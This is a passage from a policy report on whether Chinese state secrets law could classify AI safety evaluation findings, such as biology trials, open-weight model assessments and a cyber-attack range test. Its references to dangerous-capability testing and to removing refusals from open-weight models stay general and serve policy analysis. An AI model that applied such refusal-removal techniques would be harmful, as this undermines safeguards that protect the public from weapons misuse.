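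Officials who are unsure whether a finding is secret have good reason to refer it, because that passes the decision to someone else. Under Article 51, they can face criticism, and in serious cases disciplinary action, both for failing to designate a secret and for designating something that should not be one. Some harmless findings will therefore probably spend weeks under protection before anyone clears them.

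### Would officials amend a catalogue instead?

The implementing regulations do not extend a ruling under Article 25 beyond the matter that the unit reported, so a second laboratory with a similar finding would have to make its own report. Officials could cover all such findings at once by amending a catalogue, and laboratories with the power to designate secrets could then apply the new entry themselves.

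Article 12 requires officials to adjust catalogues promptly as circumstances change, but it sets no deadline. More than 16 years passed between the two versions of the surveying catalogue. One catalogue isn't enough to show how fast officials would act on AI, and the authority's new power to write catalogues on its own might speed up the process. But officials are more likely to respond to an unexpected finding first through the procedure for unclear matters, which takes weeks.

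An amendment could presumably also apply to an unpublished finding that a laboratory already holds, although the rules do not address this directly. It could not apply to a finding the laboratory had already lawfully published. Outsiders might not learn of the amendment, because officials may circulate it only within the sector.

### Does the rule on combined data cover AI findings?

Article 35 of the 2025 Designation Rules has a separate procedure for data that become sensitive when combined or linked. It applies when no catalogue covers the combined data, but they reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the State Secrets Law's harm tests. The organ or unit must first protect the data and then report them to the central department in charge of the sector, which decides whether they are secret.

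AI testing can easily produce such data. Suppose an institute asks 40 models 500 questions each, with each question about one ordinary step in a process that could end in a dangerous substance. No single answer is harmful, but together the 20,000 answers show which model is best at each step, and someone could use that to choose a model for each stage of the work. The institute might have to report the full table of scores even though it could publish any single row.

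The rule does not define "a certain precision or scale", so the institute has no numerical threshold to guide it, such as the 25 square kilometres in the surveying list. It is also doubtful whether the rule covers a headline conclusion. A sentence stating that current models can help with every step summarises the data, but it is not a large or precise dataset. If officials wanted to keep that sentence secret, the procedure for unclear matters would be a better fit.

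The institute might not know which department to ask, since Article 35 does not name the one in charge of AI and several could claim authority over a set of questions about chemistry. Article 35 also sets no deadline for the department's decision, whereas a secrecy authority must rule on an unclear matter within 10 working days. The institute would have to keep protecting the table until the department answered.

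## Who could classify a finding, and what must a company do?

A catalogue entry makes a finding secret only when a body with the power to designate secrets applies it. Most laboratories and companies lack that power, but they can produce state secrets if they work on a project that someone else has classified.

### Who has the power to designate?

Article 17 of the State Secrets Law bases the power to classify information mainly on government rank. Article 12 of the 2015 Provisions applies the same ranking to science and technology secrets.

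| Body | Levels it may designate |
|---|---|
| Central state organs | Top secret, highly secret, secret |
| Provincial organs | Top secret, highly secret, secret |
| Organs of larger cities (those divided into districts) | Highly secret, secret |
| Others, including universities and companies | Only what a higher body has authorised |

Central, provincial and city organs can authorise other bodies to classify information within the organ's own field and up to its own classification level. Under the 2025 Designation Rules, the organ must give the authorisation in writing and state the levels, matters and period it covers. The period is usually five years at most. The organ must answer an application for authorisation within 30 days, and the authorised body cannot pass the power on.

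An organ can authorise a body that "often" produces secrets listed in the sector's catalogue. Article 53 defines "often" as an average of at least six new secret items a year over the past three years. An organ can also authorise a body that does classified work for it, but only for specific matters. A laboratory that has just started testing AI models would probably not meet the six-item threshold, so it is more likely to get authority for a particular project.

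If no department is clearly in charge or an application covers several sectors, the state secrecy authority or its provincial counterpart can directly grant the power to classify. This could suit an AI laboratory whose tests cover both biology and computer security.

Article 17 lets the police and the state security organs designate secrets within their own work "according to prescribed authority", and the 2025 Designation Rules leave the details of that authorisation to separate measures. A police institute that tested a model's hacking ability might therefore have powers that a civilian institute of the same rank lacks. The Central Military Commission makes the detailed rules for the army.

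### From finding to marked document

Suppose a laboratory has the necessary authority and a catalogue entry covers its finding. Under Article 17 of the implementing regulations, designation should happen as soon as the secret arises, so the laboratory should not wait until someone writes a paper. The procedure is as follows:

1. The employee handling the matter protects it and proposes a level, a period and permitted readers, using the catalogue.
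2. The responsible officer reviews the proposal and approves it. The head of the laboratory holds this role by law and can appoint others to share it, but they cannot appoint anyone else.
3. The laboratory makes a written record of the employee, the officer and the basis for the decision.
4. The laboratory marks the document with its level, a star and its period. For example, "机密★20年" means highly secret for 20 years. If marking is impossible or unsuitable, the laboratory notifies the permitted readers in writing.

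Provinces can vary the details. Under Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026, the employee marks the document before the officer reviews it, so a mark on a document there does not prove that the officer has approved the designation.

Under Article 23 of the 2015 Provisions, most bodies that designate a science and technology secret must also report the designation to the government science department at their level within 20 working days. Provincial science departments and central bodies report to the science ministry by 31 December each year. The ministry should therefore learn of designated AI findings within about a year, even if other laboratories do not.

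If two bodies produce a secret together, the lead body designates it after consulting the other. A company that helped a state institute with a test might therefore be consulted on the decision but have no veto.

### What if the laboratory has no authority?

A laboratory without the authority to classify a finding must protect it and ask another body to classify it. Under Article 15 of the 2015 Provisions, the laboratory asks a superior body that has this authority. If it has no superior, it asks the department in charge of its field, and if there is no such department, it asks the provincial science and technology department.

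The State Secrets Law and its implementing regulations, which rank higher, have a slightly different rule for a body with no superior. It asks either the department in charge of its field or a secrecy authority. The routes may not conflict in practice, because a provincial science department could count as the department in charge of a scientific finding. A laboratory that wanted to be safe could send its request to both the science department and a secrecy authority.

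When a catalogue clearly covers the finding, the laboratory must make its request "immediately", but none of these texts sets a deadline for the reply. The 10-working-day limit described earlier applies only to unclear matters, so a laboratory with an obvious secret could wait longer for a decision than one with a doubtful case.

Under Article 16 of the 2015 Provisions, requests concerning technologies and products that need official approval to enter the market go to the central department that grants the approval. If a chatbot needed such approval before release, its developer would apply to that department and not to the provincial science department.

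### Why a classified contract is the simplest route

Work under a classified contract can become secret through derived designation (派生定密). The work then takes its secrecy level, secrecy period and permitted readers from a matter that another body has already designated. Article 11 of the 2025 Designation Rules exempts derived designation from the limits on classification authority, so a laboratory with no authority to classify an independent finding can still mark a report top secret if the report derives from a top secret matter.

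Article 18 of the implementing regulations requires derived designation if the new material:

- is identical to the designated matter;
- involves one of its secrecy points;
- summarises it, edits it together or sets it out in more detail;
- uses it in a way for which the original body has expressly required designation.

Suppose a ministry has classified a set of test questions as highly secret and commissions a company to test ten models with them. The ministry could require the company to classify any results it obtains with the questions. Nobody would then have to find a separate catalogue entry for the results or ask whether the company had the authority to classify them. The ministry would still have needed a legal basis for classifying the questions.

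Article 29 of the 2025 Designation Rules bars derived designation where material merely arises from work on a secret and does not summarise, combine or elaborate on the secret's content. If the company noticed during the test that one model often gave wrong train times, that observation should not become secret just because the project was. The rule is harder to apply if the test revealed a dangerous ability that the ministry had not asked about. The company could argue that this was a separate discovery, and the ministry that it elaborated on the project's subject.

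The contract also creates obligations before anyone has found anything. Article 47 of the implementing regulations requires a company doing classified work to have existed in China for at least a year, to have no criminal record and to have had no leak in the past year. Its staff on the project must be Chinese nationals unless other state rules provide otherwise. The company needs a formal secrecy qualification (保密资质) only for certain work, such as weapons research or building classified computer systems. For other work, the commissioning body checks the company's ability to keep secrets and signs an agreement with it.

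For classified research, Article 34 of the 2015 Provisions requires secrecy agreements at every level down to individual researchers. The institution must also review papers, patent applications and foreign exchanges beforehand. A researcher who joins such a project will therefore usually know its results may be secret.

### A state laboratory on a classified project

Suppose a central ministry commissions a provincial laboratory to run the biology trial described earlier. The ministry classifies the project as highly secret for ten years and names the method and the score as secrecy points. The laboratory finds that the model raises beginners' success rate by 25 percentage points.

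The score involves a secrecy point, so the laboratory must make a derived designation. An employee proposes the same secrecy level, period and permitted readers that the ministry set, and the laboratory's responsible officer approves them. The laboratory needs no classification authority of its own, and nobody has to reassess whether a leak of the score would harm China. If the ministry later declassifies the matter, the laboratory should declassify its derived version too.

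Now suppose the testers discover by chance that the model can also find serious flaws in banking software. The ministry's secrecy points do not mention this, so derived designation is doubtful. The laboratory would have to look for a catalogue entry that covers the finding and, if it had no authority over that subject, ask a superior to designate it. If no entry fitted, the laboratory would use the procedure for unclear matters.

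Outside researchers might hear that the laboratory had found something dangerous and ask it for the score. Even if the laboratory thought releasing the score would do no harm, it would have to persuade the ministry first.

### A private company with no state contract

The hardest case is a private company that tests its own unreleased model and gets the same 25-point result. No government body commissioned the test, and the company has never handled a state secret. Its duties depend on whether it is a "unit involved with state secrets" (涉及国家秘密的单位), the term Article 7 of the State Secrets Law uses for the units that must manage secrecy.

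On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only employers that already work with state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's note, supports this reading. It says the 2024 amendments mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, but also warns multinationals that they may come across secrets when dealing with those bodies. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* similarly argues that the law's provision on work secrets, which uses the same term "organs and units", applies mainly to government staff.

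The law's structure also supports the narrow reading. Article 42 requires organs and units to sign secrecy agreements with enterprises they commission for classified work, which suggests that an ordinary enterprise is not already an organ or unit in this sense. And since nothing is a state secret before designation, a company with a new, undesignated finding is not yet involved with a state secret.

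On the broad reading, the rules apply to a company when it produces something that officials should designate. The best support for this reading is Article 15 of the 2015 Provisions, which requires organs, units and individuals that produce a matter needing designation to protect it and seek designation. It would be odd if this duty applied to an individual inventor but not to a company. Article 15 also provides for units with neither a superior nor a department in charge of their field, a description that fits a private company better than a state institute.

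However, the Provisions are ministry rules, so they cannot override the State Secrets Law. Article 3 also limits them to organs, units and individuals "involved with" science and technology secrets, so whether they apply to a company still depends on whether it is involved with such secrets.

Separating the duties makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Appointing a responsible officer, training staff and keeping a table of secret items make sense only for an employer that regularly handles secrets, so the narrow reading suits these duties better. But Article 15 depends on what someone has produced, so the broad reading is more persuasive for a company that knows its finding is likely to meet the harm test.

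These texts do not clearly require a company without a state contract to screen every test result for state secrets. If a result plainly concerned weapons or national defence, the cautious course would be to restrict access and ask the department in charge of its field or, if there was none, the provincial science department. The company might be unable to check the relevant catalogue itself.

The company could also argue that its finding is a trade secret (商业秘密), which officials may not designate as a state secret under Article 29 of the 2025 Designation Rules. This argument is strong for a training method whose main value is commercial, but weaker for evidence that a model helps people build weapons. An official could say that such evidence was never merely a trade secret, and the State Secrets Law, which prevails over the 2025 rules, requires designation if a leak may harm national security.

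It is also unclear whether officials could classify the finding against the company's wishes. Article 49 of the 2025 Designation Rules lets a department in charge of a field correct an improper decision by a lower "organ or unit" and designate the matter directly. On the narrow reading, the company is not a unit, so this power does not apply to it. A regulator that received the test results could still write its own assessment and designate that, but the rules do not specify how this would affect the company's original file.

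### A university researcher working alone

Suppose a university lecturer tests an open-weight model on her own computer at home, without a grant, and finds that it gives dangerous help. The 2015 Provisions set out a separate procedure for scientific results completed by an individual. She must protect the result, have it evaluated and tested until it is confirmed as mature and reliable, and then ask the provincial science and technology department to classify it.

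This route suits an inventor with a new machine better than a lecturer who has a worrying test score. Article 15 does not specify who should do the evaluation, and she would have to show the score to someone before any official had decided who may read it. As discussed earlier, it is also unclear whether a score counts as a "result". The department might have to refuse her request under the exclusion for matters where it is hard to control who reads them.

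The Provisions do not explain when work belongs to an individual. If the lecturer had used the university's computers or done the test as part of her job, the university could treat the finding as its own. It would then classify the finding if it had the authority, or otherwise ask its superior body, which might be the education ministry or a provincial government. A university with classified projects is clearly a unit involved with state secrets, so the doubt about private companies does not apply to it.

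Postgraduate students are subject to additional rules. In 2016, the education ministry, the state secrecy authority and the State Council's academic degrees committee issued *涉密研究生与涉密学位论文管理办法*, on classified postgraduates and theses. It defines classified postgraduates as those who take part directly in classified teaching or research, or who handle many state secrets. A student who helped the lecturer at home would not meet this definition, but one who joined the state laboratory's project would.

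Classified postgraduates can generally handle only matters at the lowest level of secrecy. A supervisor must apply for a student to have access to highly secret material, and the institution must approve. If a student on the project made a discovery that then became highly secret, the student might need permission to keep working on it.

### Is it safer to classify too much or too little?

The written penalties for the two mistakes are alike. The 2025 Designation Rules penalise both, and Article 58 of the State Secrets Law provides for disciplinary action for either, but only if the consequences are serious.

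Serious consequences are easier to see when officials classify too little than when they classify too much. If an undesignated finding reaches a foreign newspaper and causes a scandal, investigators can ask who decided not to protect it. Article 67 of the implementing regulations lists failure to designate secrets lawfully among the grounds for punishment after a leak, and mentions criminal liability where the conduct amounts to a crime. If officials wrongly classify a finding, a hospital may keep using an unsafe model because nobody warned it. The hospital would probably never learn of the finding, so nobody would complain.

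Courts appear to do little to correct excessive secrecy. *政府信息公开中对涉及国家秘密信息的审查与认定* (2020) is a case note that the city of Ningguo reposted from a WeChat account about Beijing administrative rulings. According to the note, when someone requests government information that an agency has designated secret, judges should check whether the agency documented the procedure and basis for the designation, but they do not review whether the designation was lawful. Information that officials should originally have published must still be withheld once it is a state secret. The note summarizes one case, and other courts might review designations more closely.

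Officials can correct each other's decisions. Article 28 of Henan's rules requires secrecy authorities to have a designation corrected if the body that made it lacked authority, ignored the catalogue or failed to follow the procedure. Under Article 26 of the implementing regulations, an organ or unit can also object to another's designation and, if necessary, take the dispute to a secrecy authority. Until the dispute is resolved, everyone must protect the matter at the highest level that any party claims. Article 26 does not give individual researchers the right to object or, on the narrow reading, private companies.

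The system for granting authority may also slightly encourage secrecy. A body that received authority because it "often" produces secrets should lose it if it stops doing so, so a laboratory that wanted to keep its authority would have a reason to keep classifying six items a year as secret.

But classification burdens the people who must protect the secret. Under *泄密案件查处办法*, the state secrecy authority's 2018 rules on investigating leaks, a secret counts as leaked if it goes beyond its permitted circle and nobody can show that unauthorised people did not learn it. A missing top secret document counts as leaked after 10 days, and a missing document at a lower level after 60. A small laboratory might therefore prefer to have fewer secrets to protect. The 2024 revision also created liability for failing to review secrets for release when that failure has serious consequences, according to the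 Mengcheng County government's account.

Researchers also have reasons to resist classification. Staff in classified posts need approval to travel abroad, and the State Secrets Law restricts their travel and employment for a period after they leave. Article 38 of the 2015 Provisions bars employers from denying researchers prizes or promotion because their classified work is unsuitable for publication, which suggests that officials knew secrecy could damage careers.

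The rules give officials more reason to fear classifying too little than classifying too much. This is an inference from the rules themselves, because two searches found no Chinese legal scholarship on which mistake officials fear more. A private company that wants to publish a finding has a reason to avoid classification, because it could lose control of the finding if it asks for a decision.

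## Could findings that AI helps people build weapons be made secret?

A finding that an AI system helps people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons meets the harm test in the 2015 Provisions more easily than most capability findings, because a leak could help someone carry out an attack. But officials would have a much stronger case for classifying prompts that work than a test score alone, especially if anyone can download the model and test it.

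### The case for designation

An official who wanted to designate a weapons finding could argue as follows:

1. The finding bears on national security.
2. If it leaked, someone planning an attack could use it.
3. This would weaken China's capacity to maintain public order, which is one of the harms in Article 9.
4. The harm only has to be possible.
5. None of the exclusions in Article 11 applies, so officials must designate the finding as secret.

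The link to national security is easy to show for biology. Article 3 of China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, makes biosecurity an important part of national security, and Article 2 applies the law to preventing bioterrorism and defending against biological weapons. Few people would dispute the link for chemical or nuclear weapons.

How much a leak would help an attacker depends on which of the six parts described earlier got out. The most helpful would be working prompts and accurate output that goes beyond what a library offers. The headline conclusion and the score would help least, because an attacker would learn from them only that the model is worth trying.

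An official could probably argue successfully that helping an attacker weakens the state, though this is less obvious. Article 9 refers to a loss of *capacity* (能力), and a leaked prompt leaves the police with the same officers, laboratories and equipment as before. On a strict reading, the leak increases the threat without reducing the capacity to meet it. The official could answer that capacity is only meaningful relative to the threat. The State Secrets Law supports the official's position, since it requires only that a leak may damage national security or interests, and a successful attack would damage both.

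Because possible harm is enough, the official does not have to estimate how likely an attack is. A low likelihood need not reduce the secrecy level either, because Article 10 bases the level on how much damage a leak could do. A finding that could contribute to mass casualties might therefore overcome the presumption against top secret status, even if hardly anyone would try to use it.

### The case against designation

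A critic could reply that a leak does little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. Before releasing an open-weight model, OpenAI examined in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) how much the model would add to what people could already do with existing ones, including the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The same reasoning applies to a report about a model. If three downloadable models already give an attacker the same help, a leaked report about a fourth adds very little. Article 9 does not require officials to make this comparison, though it is hard to judge the consequences of a leak without it.

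The critic could also argue that an attacker learns nothing from a score alone. Someone who knew only the two percentages from the hypothetical biology trial would still have to get the same help from the model. This argument is good when applied to a single score but weaker when applied to a ranking, because an attacker who read a comparison of ten models could go straight to the most helpful one.

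Governments have nevertheless published comparisons that could help an attacker choose a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute that tests AI models, published one in 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. This is only weak evidence of what a Chinese official would do, because the finding embarrassed a Chinese company and not an American one.

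One could also object that the information is already public, but this works for a finding only if the finding itself is public, because people can download a model without knowing what it can do. The objection may also work for some harmful output. An answer that merely repeats a textbook is already public, so the exclusion in Article 11 should apply. An official could respond that the model had selected and combined scattered facts in a way that no textbook does. The laboratory would then need specialists to compare the answer with the published literature, which would be slow for thousands of answers.

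### A real trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

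The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instructions on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless stand-in materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous answers.

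The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made beginners worse. But so few people succeeded that the result is also poor evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with the models and 18.8 per cent without. They calculated that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

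After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit. Participants with the models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Overall, the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little but did not visibly help them finish.

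### What if the trial had taken place in China?

Suppose a provincial institute in China had run the same trial for a ministry and got the same results. The main finding, that the models did not help people finish, would be hard to classify as secret because it would, if anything, discourage an attacker. Publishing it would not damage China's reputation either, and if the models were Chinese, their developers would welcome it. The figures of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent should be treated the same way, since they only express that finding in numbers.

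The detailed results are slightly more sensitive than the headline finding, because an attacker could infer from them which parts of the work still need a human expert. Hong and colleagues report that participants got usable step-by-step help with one task, while the models often gave wrong answers in another. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. A Chinese official might agree to publish the headline finding but want to withhold the breakdown by task.

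If the Chinese institute used the published method, officials could not classify that method. Hong and colleagues have put their statistical plan and analysis code online, and their paper describes each task and how they judged success. But if the institute made the tasks more like real weapons work, officials could classify those changes.

The chat logs would be the most sensitive material. Participants with access to the models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total over the trial. The paper lists the plan and the code as public files, but not the logs. In China, officials could try to classify the logs as prompts and outputs, or use the procedure for data that become sensitive when combined. Because the trial used stand-in materials, much of the advice would concern routine laboratory skills, which would weaken the officials' case.

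Even a harmless null result could become secret, because officials can designate secrecy points when they approve a project, before anyone knows the results. If the ministry had designated the score as a secrecy point at that stage, the two percentages would have been secret as soon as the statisticians calculated them.

A positive result would be easier to classify. If the trial had found the success rates that the researchers planned for, its main finding would have been that AI more than doubled beginners' success. That finding might encourage an attacker to try the models.

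Releasing null results while classifying positive ones would also mislead outsiders. Suppose five Chinese institutes tested the same model, two found that it gave substantial help, and officials released only the other three results. A foreign government that read those three reports would reasonably conclude that the model was safe. If it knew about the policy, it might instead treat every unpublished trial as a warning, even when the institute was still writing its report.

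### Can officials classify a finding about a model that anyone can download?

The 2015 Provisions exclude matters from secrecy if their readership is difficult to control. The 2025 Designation Rules exclude them only if control is impossible (无法), so a researcher who wanted to publish would have a stronger case under the Provisions. Under either text, the researcher would argue that officials cannot control who knows a fact that outsiders can discover for themselves.

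Outsiders do test Chinese models in this way. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the model's weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access or change the model during the test. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set up the model correctly.

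CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, in late 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it has published preliminary results for Kimi K3. Developers make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with 12 open models, at least eight of them Chinese, in its evaluations of biological weapons risk.

An outside test does not necessarily make public what a Chinese institute has found about the same model, though. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct or helped anyone. If a Chinese institute had also found that GLM-5.2 readily answers such questions, officials should no longer be able to designate that finding as secret. But a finding that the answers enable beginners to succeed would not have become public through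 the US report.

The exclusion for knowledge that is difficult to control goes further, because it can apply before anyone else has published. Its strength should depend on how easily outsiders can repeat the test. They can send a list of questions to a downloaded model in days or weeks, but few groups could repeat the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Officials could plausibly keep a result like that secret for a year or more.

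For an easy test of an open-weight model, the exclusion should apply to the headline conclusion and probably to the score. Officials could still rely on the narrower reading discussed earlier, that they only have to control the institute's own file. But they can restrict access to almost any file, so under that reading the exclusion would rarely apply. The exclusion makes more sense if it also covers facts that many people can readily find out.

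Keeping a Chinese test score of 43 per cent secret would protect hardly anything if a foreign institute had already published a score of 40 per cent for the same model. An official could still try to treat the exact score as secret, separately from the conclusion, because two laboratories rarely get exactly the same number and the Chinese one might remain unknown after a foreign test. CAISI warns that tests through the developer's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. It also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

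The exclusion does not cover the rest of the method. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and the public knows CAISI's result, but CAISI keeps its biology questions private. A Chinese institute could also keep its questions private, and officials could designate the questions and answer key as secret, but not the general idea of asking a model dangerous questions and counting the answers, because that is widely known.

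The prompts and techniques that remove a model's refusals are a harder case. People already know that refusals can be removed from open-weight models, and CAISI states this in its assessment. But a particular technique may be new, and leaking it would do lasting harm because nobody can recall the copies of the model that people have downloaded. There is therefore more reason to publish the score once the weights are released, but less reason to publish the technique.

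Publishing a fix would mostly be safe. If Z.ai retrained GLM-5.2 to refuse dangerous help, an attacker could keep using the old version, but would learn little about that version from a description of the retraining. Officials would have a better case for keeping secret the gaps Z.ai had found in the new version's safeguards.

This applies less clearly to a model whose weights are private. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026 and found that the model exceeded all its human expert scores on written tests of biological knowledge (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio could do this only because it had access before the release. If a Chinese developer tested an unreleased model and let nobody else use it, officials could control the finding quite easily.

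If the developer later released the model's weights, outsiders could repeat the test. But a finding that officials had already classified would stay secret until they declassified it. Until then, the people most likely to know about the danger could not warn those who had downloaded the model.

### Do biosecurity rules add their own secrecy?

Article 86 of the Biosecurity Law (2020 text) requires government bodies and other organizations to protect biosecurity information that is a state secret under the State Secrets Law and other secrecy rules. The law does not by itself make AI findings secret, so an official would need a catalogue entry or a ruling from a secrecy authority to classify them. It is unknown whether the catalogues for health, chemicals or nuclear matters contain an entry that covers such findings.

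China's legislature amended the Biosecurity Law on 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. A machine translation of the National People's Congress' *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) shows that the amended version keeps the articles on national security, information sharing and public information.

Article 17 of the Biosecurity Law could help a researcher who wanted to publish. It sets up a system for releasing biosecurity information, including warnings about major risks. The members of a national coordination mechanism are responsible for these warnings, and they include the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs departments and military bodies. A finding that a popular model helps beginners produce a pathogen could count as such a warning. The researcher could then argue that the law requires officials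 to publish the finding and that they therefore can't classify it, because the implementing regulations of the State Secrets Law forbid classifying anything that must by law be public.

The argument is ingenious but probably too ambitious. Article 17 specifies which bodies release warnings, but it does not clearly require them to release every warning they have. Officials might even use it against the researcher by saying that a laboratory should leave major warnings to the departments. Article 16 requires departments to share biosecurity data within the government through a national platform, but it does not give the public access.

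The law also reduces what officials can claim to protect. Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons. The government already tells the public, at least in general terms, what it considers dangerous, so naming only a category from such a list in a headline conclusion would reveal little.

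Sharing harmful output may be illegal even if the output is not classified as a state secret. Article 61 forbids helping others in any way to develop or make biological weapons, so a researcher who knowingly gave an attacker working instructions could break this rule. Officials may therefore have less need to classify dangerous text, although classifying it would also impose rules on storage and access.

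The rules on pathogen research mostly concern physical safety. The Biosecurity Law's chapter on pathogen laboratories covers permits, security, staff access, waste and accidents, and none of its articles makes research results secret. Separate regulations on these laboratories, as amended in 2018, require the health and veterinary departments to tell each other the number and location of laboratories and what experiments the highest-security ones carry out. A test that only involves asking a chatbot questions would not need a pathogen laboratory, but a practical trial might if its organisers used real pathogens instead of harmless materials.

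### Chemical and nuclear weapons, and defence rules

The harm test works much the same way for chemical weapons. But the Biosecurity Law covers biological toxins and not other chemical weapons, so its provisions on public warnings would not apply to most chemical findings. A researcher would have to rely on the general exclusions.

For nuclear weapons, the argument about beginners is weaker, because even an excellent plan is useless without materials that are very hard to get, but the link to national defence is stronger. A model's answer might also match information that China has already classified, perhaps without the testers realising. If they had never worked from the classified material, this would not be derived designation, and they would have to treat the answer as a new matter and ask a body with the right authority to decide whether to classify it.

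As explained earlier, Article 41 of the 2015 Provisions leaves defence science to other rules, which could deprive researchers of the exclusions in Article 11. Three questions help to determine whether this has happened:

- **Who ran the test?** Article 87 of the Biosecurity Law leaves the biosecurity activities of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission. An army laboratory's test of a model would almost certainly fall under military rules.
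- **Who commissioned it?** A civilian university that tested a model under a defence contract would probably have to follow defence rules too, because the commissioning body could classify the project from the start.
- **What did it test?** A civilian safety test does not obviously involve defence science just because some questions concern weapons. The case is much closer if the questions concern nuclear weapons or China's own defences.

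A civilian finding should not become a military one just because the military belongs to the biosecurity coordination mechanism. If that were enough, any serious biosecurity report could lose the protection of the civilian rules as soon as the health ministry passed it on.

### Which parts could be secret?

The table below covers a civilian test of biological or chemical weapons risk that falls outside the defence rules. It assumes that a catalogue entry or a ruling from a secrecy authority is available. The confidence levels are judgements about how the published rules apply, and an unseen catalogue entry could change them.

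| Part of the finding | Could officials make it secret? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Headline conclusion | Probably not if the result is null, or if the model is open-weight and the test is easy to repeat. Possibly if the result is positive and outsiders cannot test the model. | Medium |
| Score | Usually the same answer as for the headline. The case for secrecy is stronger if the score ranks several models or comes from a long trial that few groups could repeat. | Medium for a simple test, low for a long trial |
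| Test method | No for a published or ordinary design. Yes for unpublished dangerous questions and answer keys. | High |
| Prompts and techniques | Yes if they are new and effective, even when the model is open-weight. | High |
| Harmful output | Yes if it is accurate and goes beyond what is already public. | High |
| Remedy | Probably not for the general approach. Yes for details that reveal remaining gaps. | Medium |

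## Could findings about AI and cyber attack be made secret?

A finding about cyber attack, unlike most weapons findings, can reveal an unrepaired flaw in a named product that people are using. Such a flaw, also called a vulnerability, lets an attacker misuse software or hardware, and it loses most of its value once the product's maker repairs it. A government may want to know about the flaw to protect its own computers or to break into someone else's. Officials could classify some cyber findings quite easily, but China also has rules that keep undisclosed flaws from most foreigners even when nobody has classified them.

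### A general score

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a score of this kind in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

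With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In a later update, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

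If a Chinese institute got the same result for a Chinese model, an official who wanted to classify it would have to explain how a leak could harm China. The score does not identify a weakness in any real network, and a high score might help the developer sell the model. If the model was open-weight, outsiders could run a similar test themselves.

The official would have a better case if the army or an intelligence service planned to use the model, because an adversary could learn from the score what to expect. The case would also be better if the simulation copied a real network. Three successes in ten attempts against a replica of a Chinese power company's network would suggest that the real network was vulnerable.

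### A list of unrepaired flaws

Suppose a model finds 40 unrepaired flaws in products that Chinese hospitals and ministries use. Anyone who obtained the list could exploit the flaws immediately, so a leak could weaken China's defence and public security capacity. The exclusions in the 2015 Provisions would not help a researcher much, because the flaws are unpublished and known to only a few people. The researcher could argue that other laboratories with similar models will soon find the same flaws, but nobody can check that prediction until another laboratory reports one of them.

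If nobody in China used the products, a leak would not endanger Chinese computers. An official could still argue that a leak would weaken national defence, because China's intelligence services could use the flaws abroad until the makers repaired them. On this argument, telling the makers would itself cause the harm. By contrast, an official who wanted to protect Chinese hospitals would usually want the makers to know as soon as possible. Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions does not distinguish between these motives, so either official could try to designate a list of flaws as secret, with opposite consequences for the software's users.

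Secrecy can also last far longer than a flaw takes to repair. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites a figure of nine days between report and repair in 2018 and 2019. Even the lowest level of secrecy can last ten years. Officials could avoid this problem by specifying that secrecy ends when the repair is published. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to ask for early declassification, and an official could refuse for a while on the ground that many users had not yet installed the repair.

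### The tool that found them

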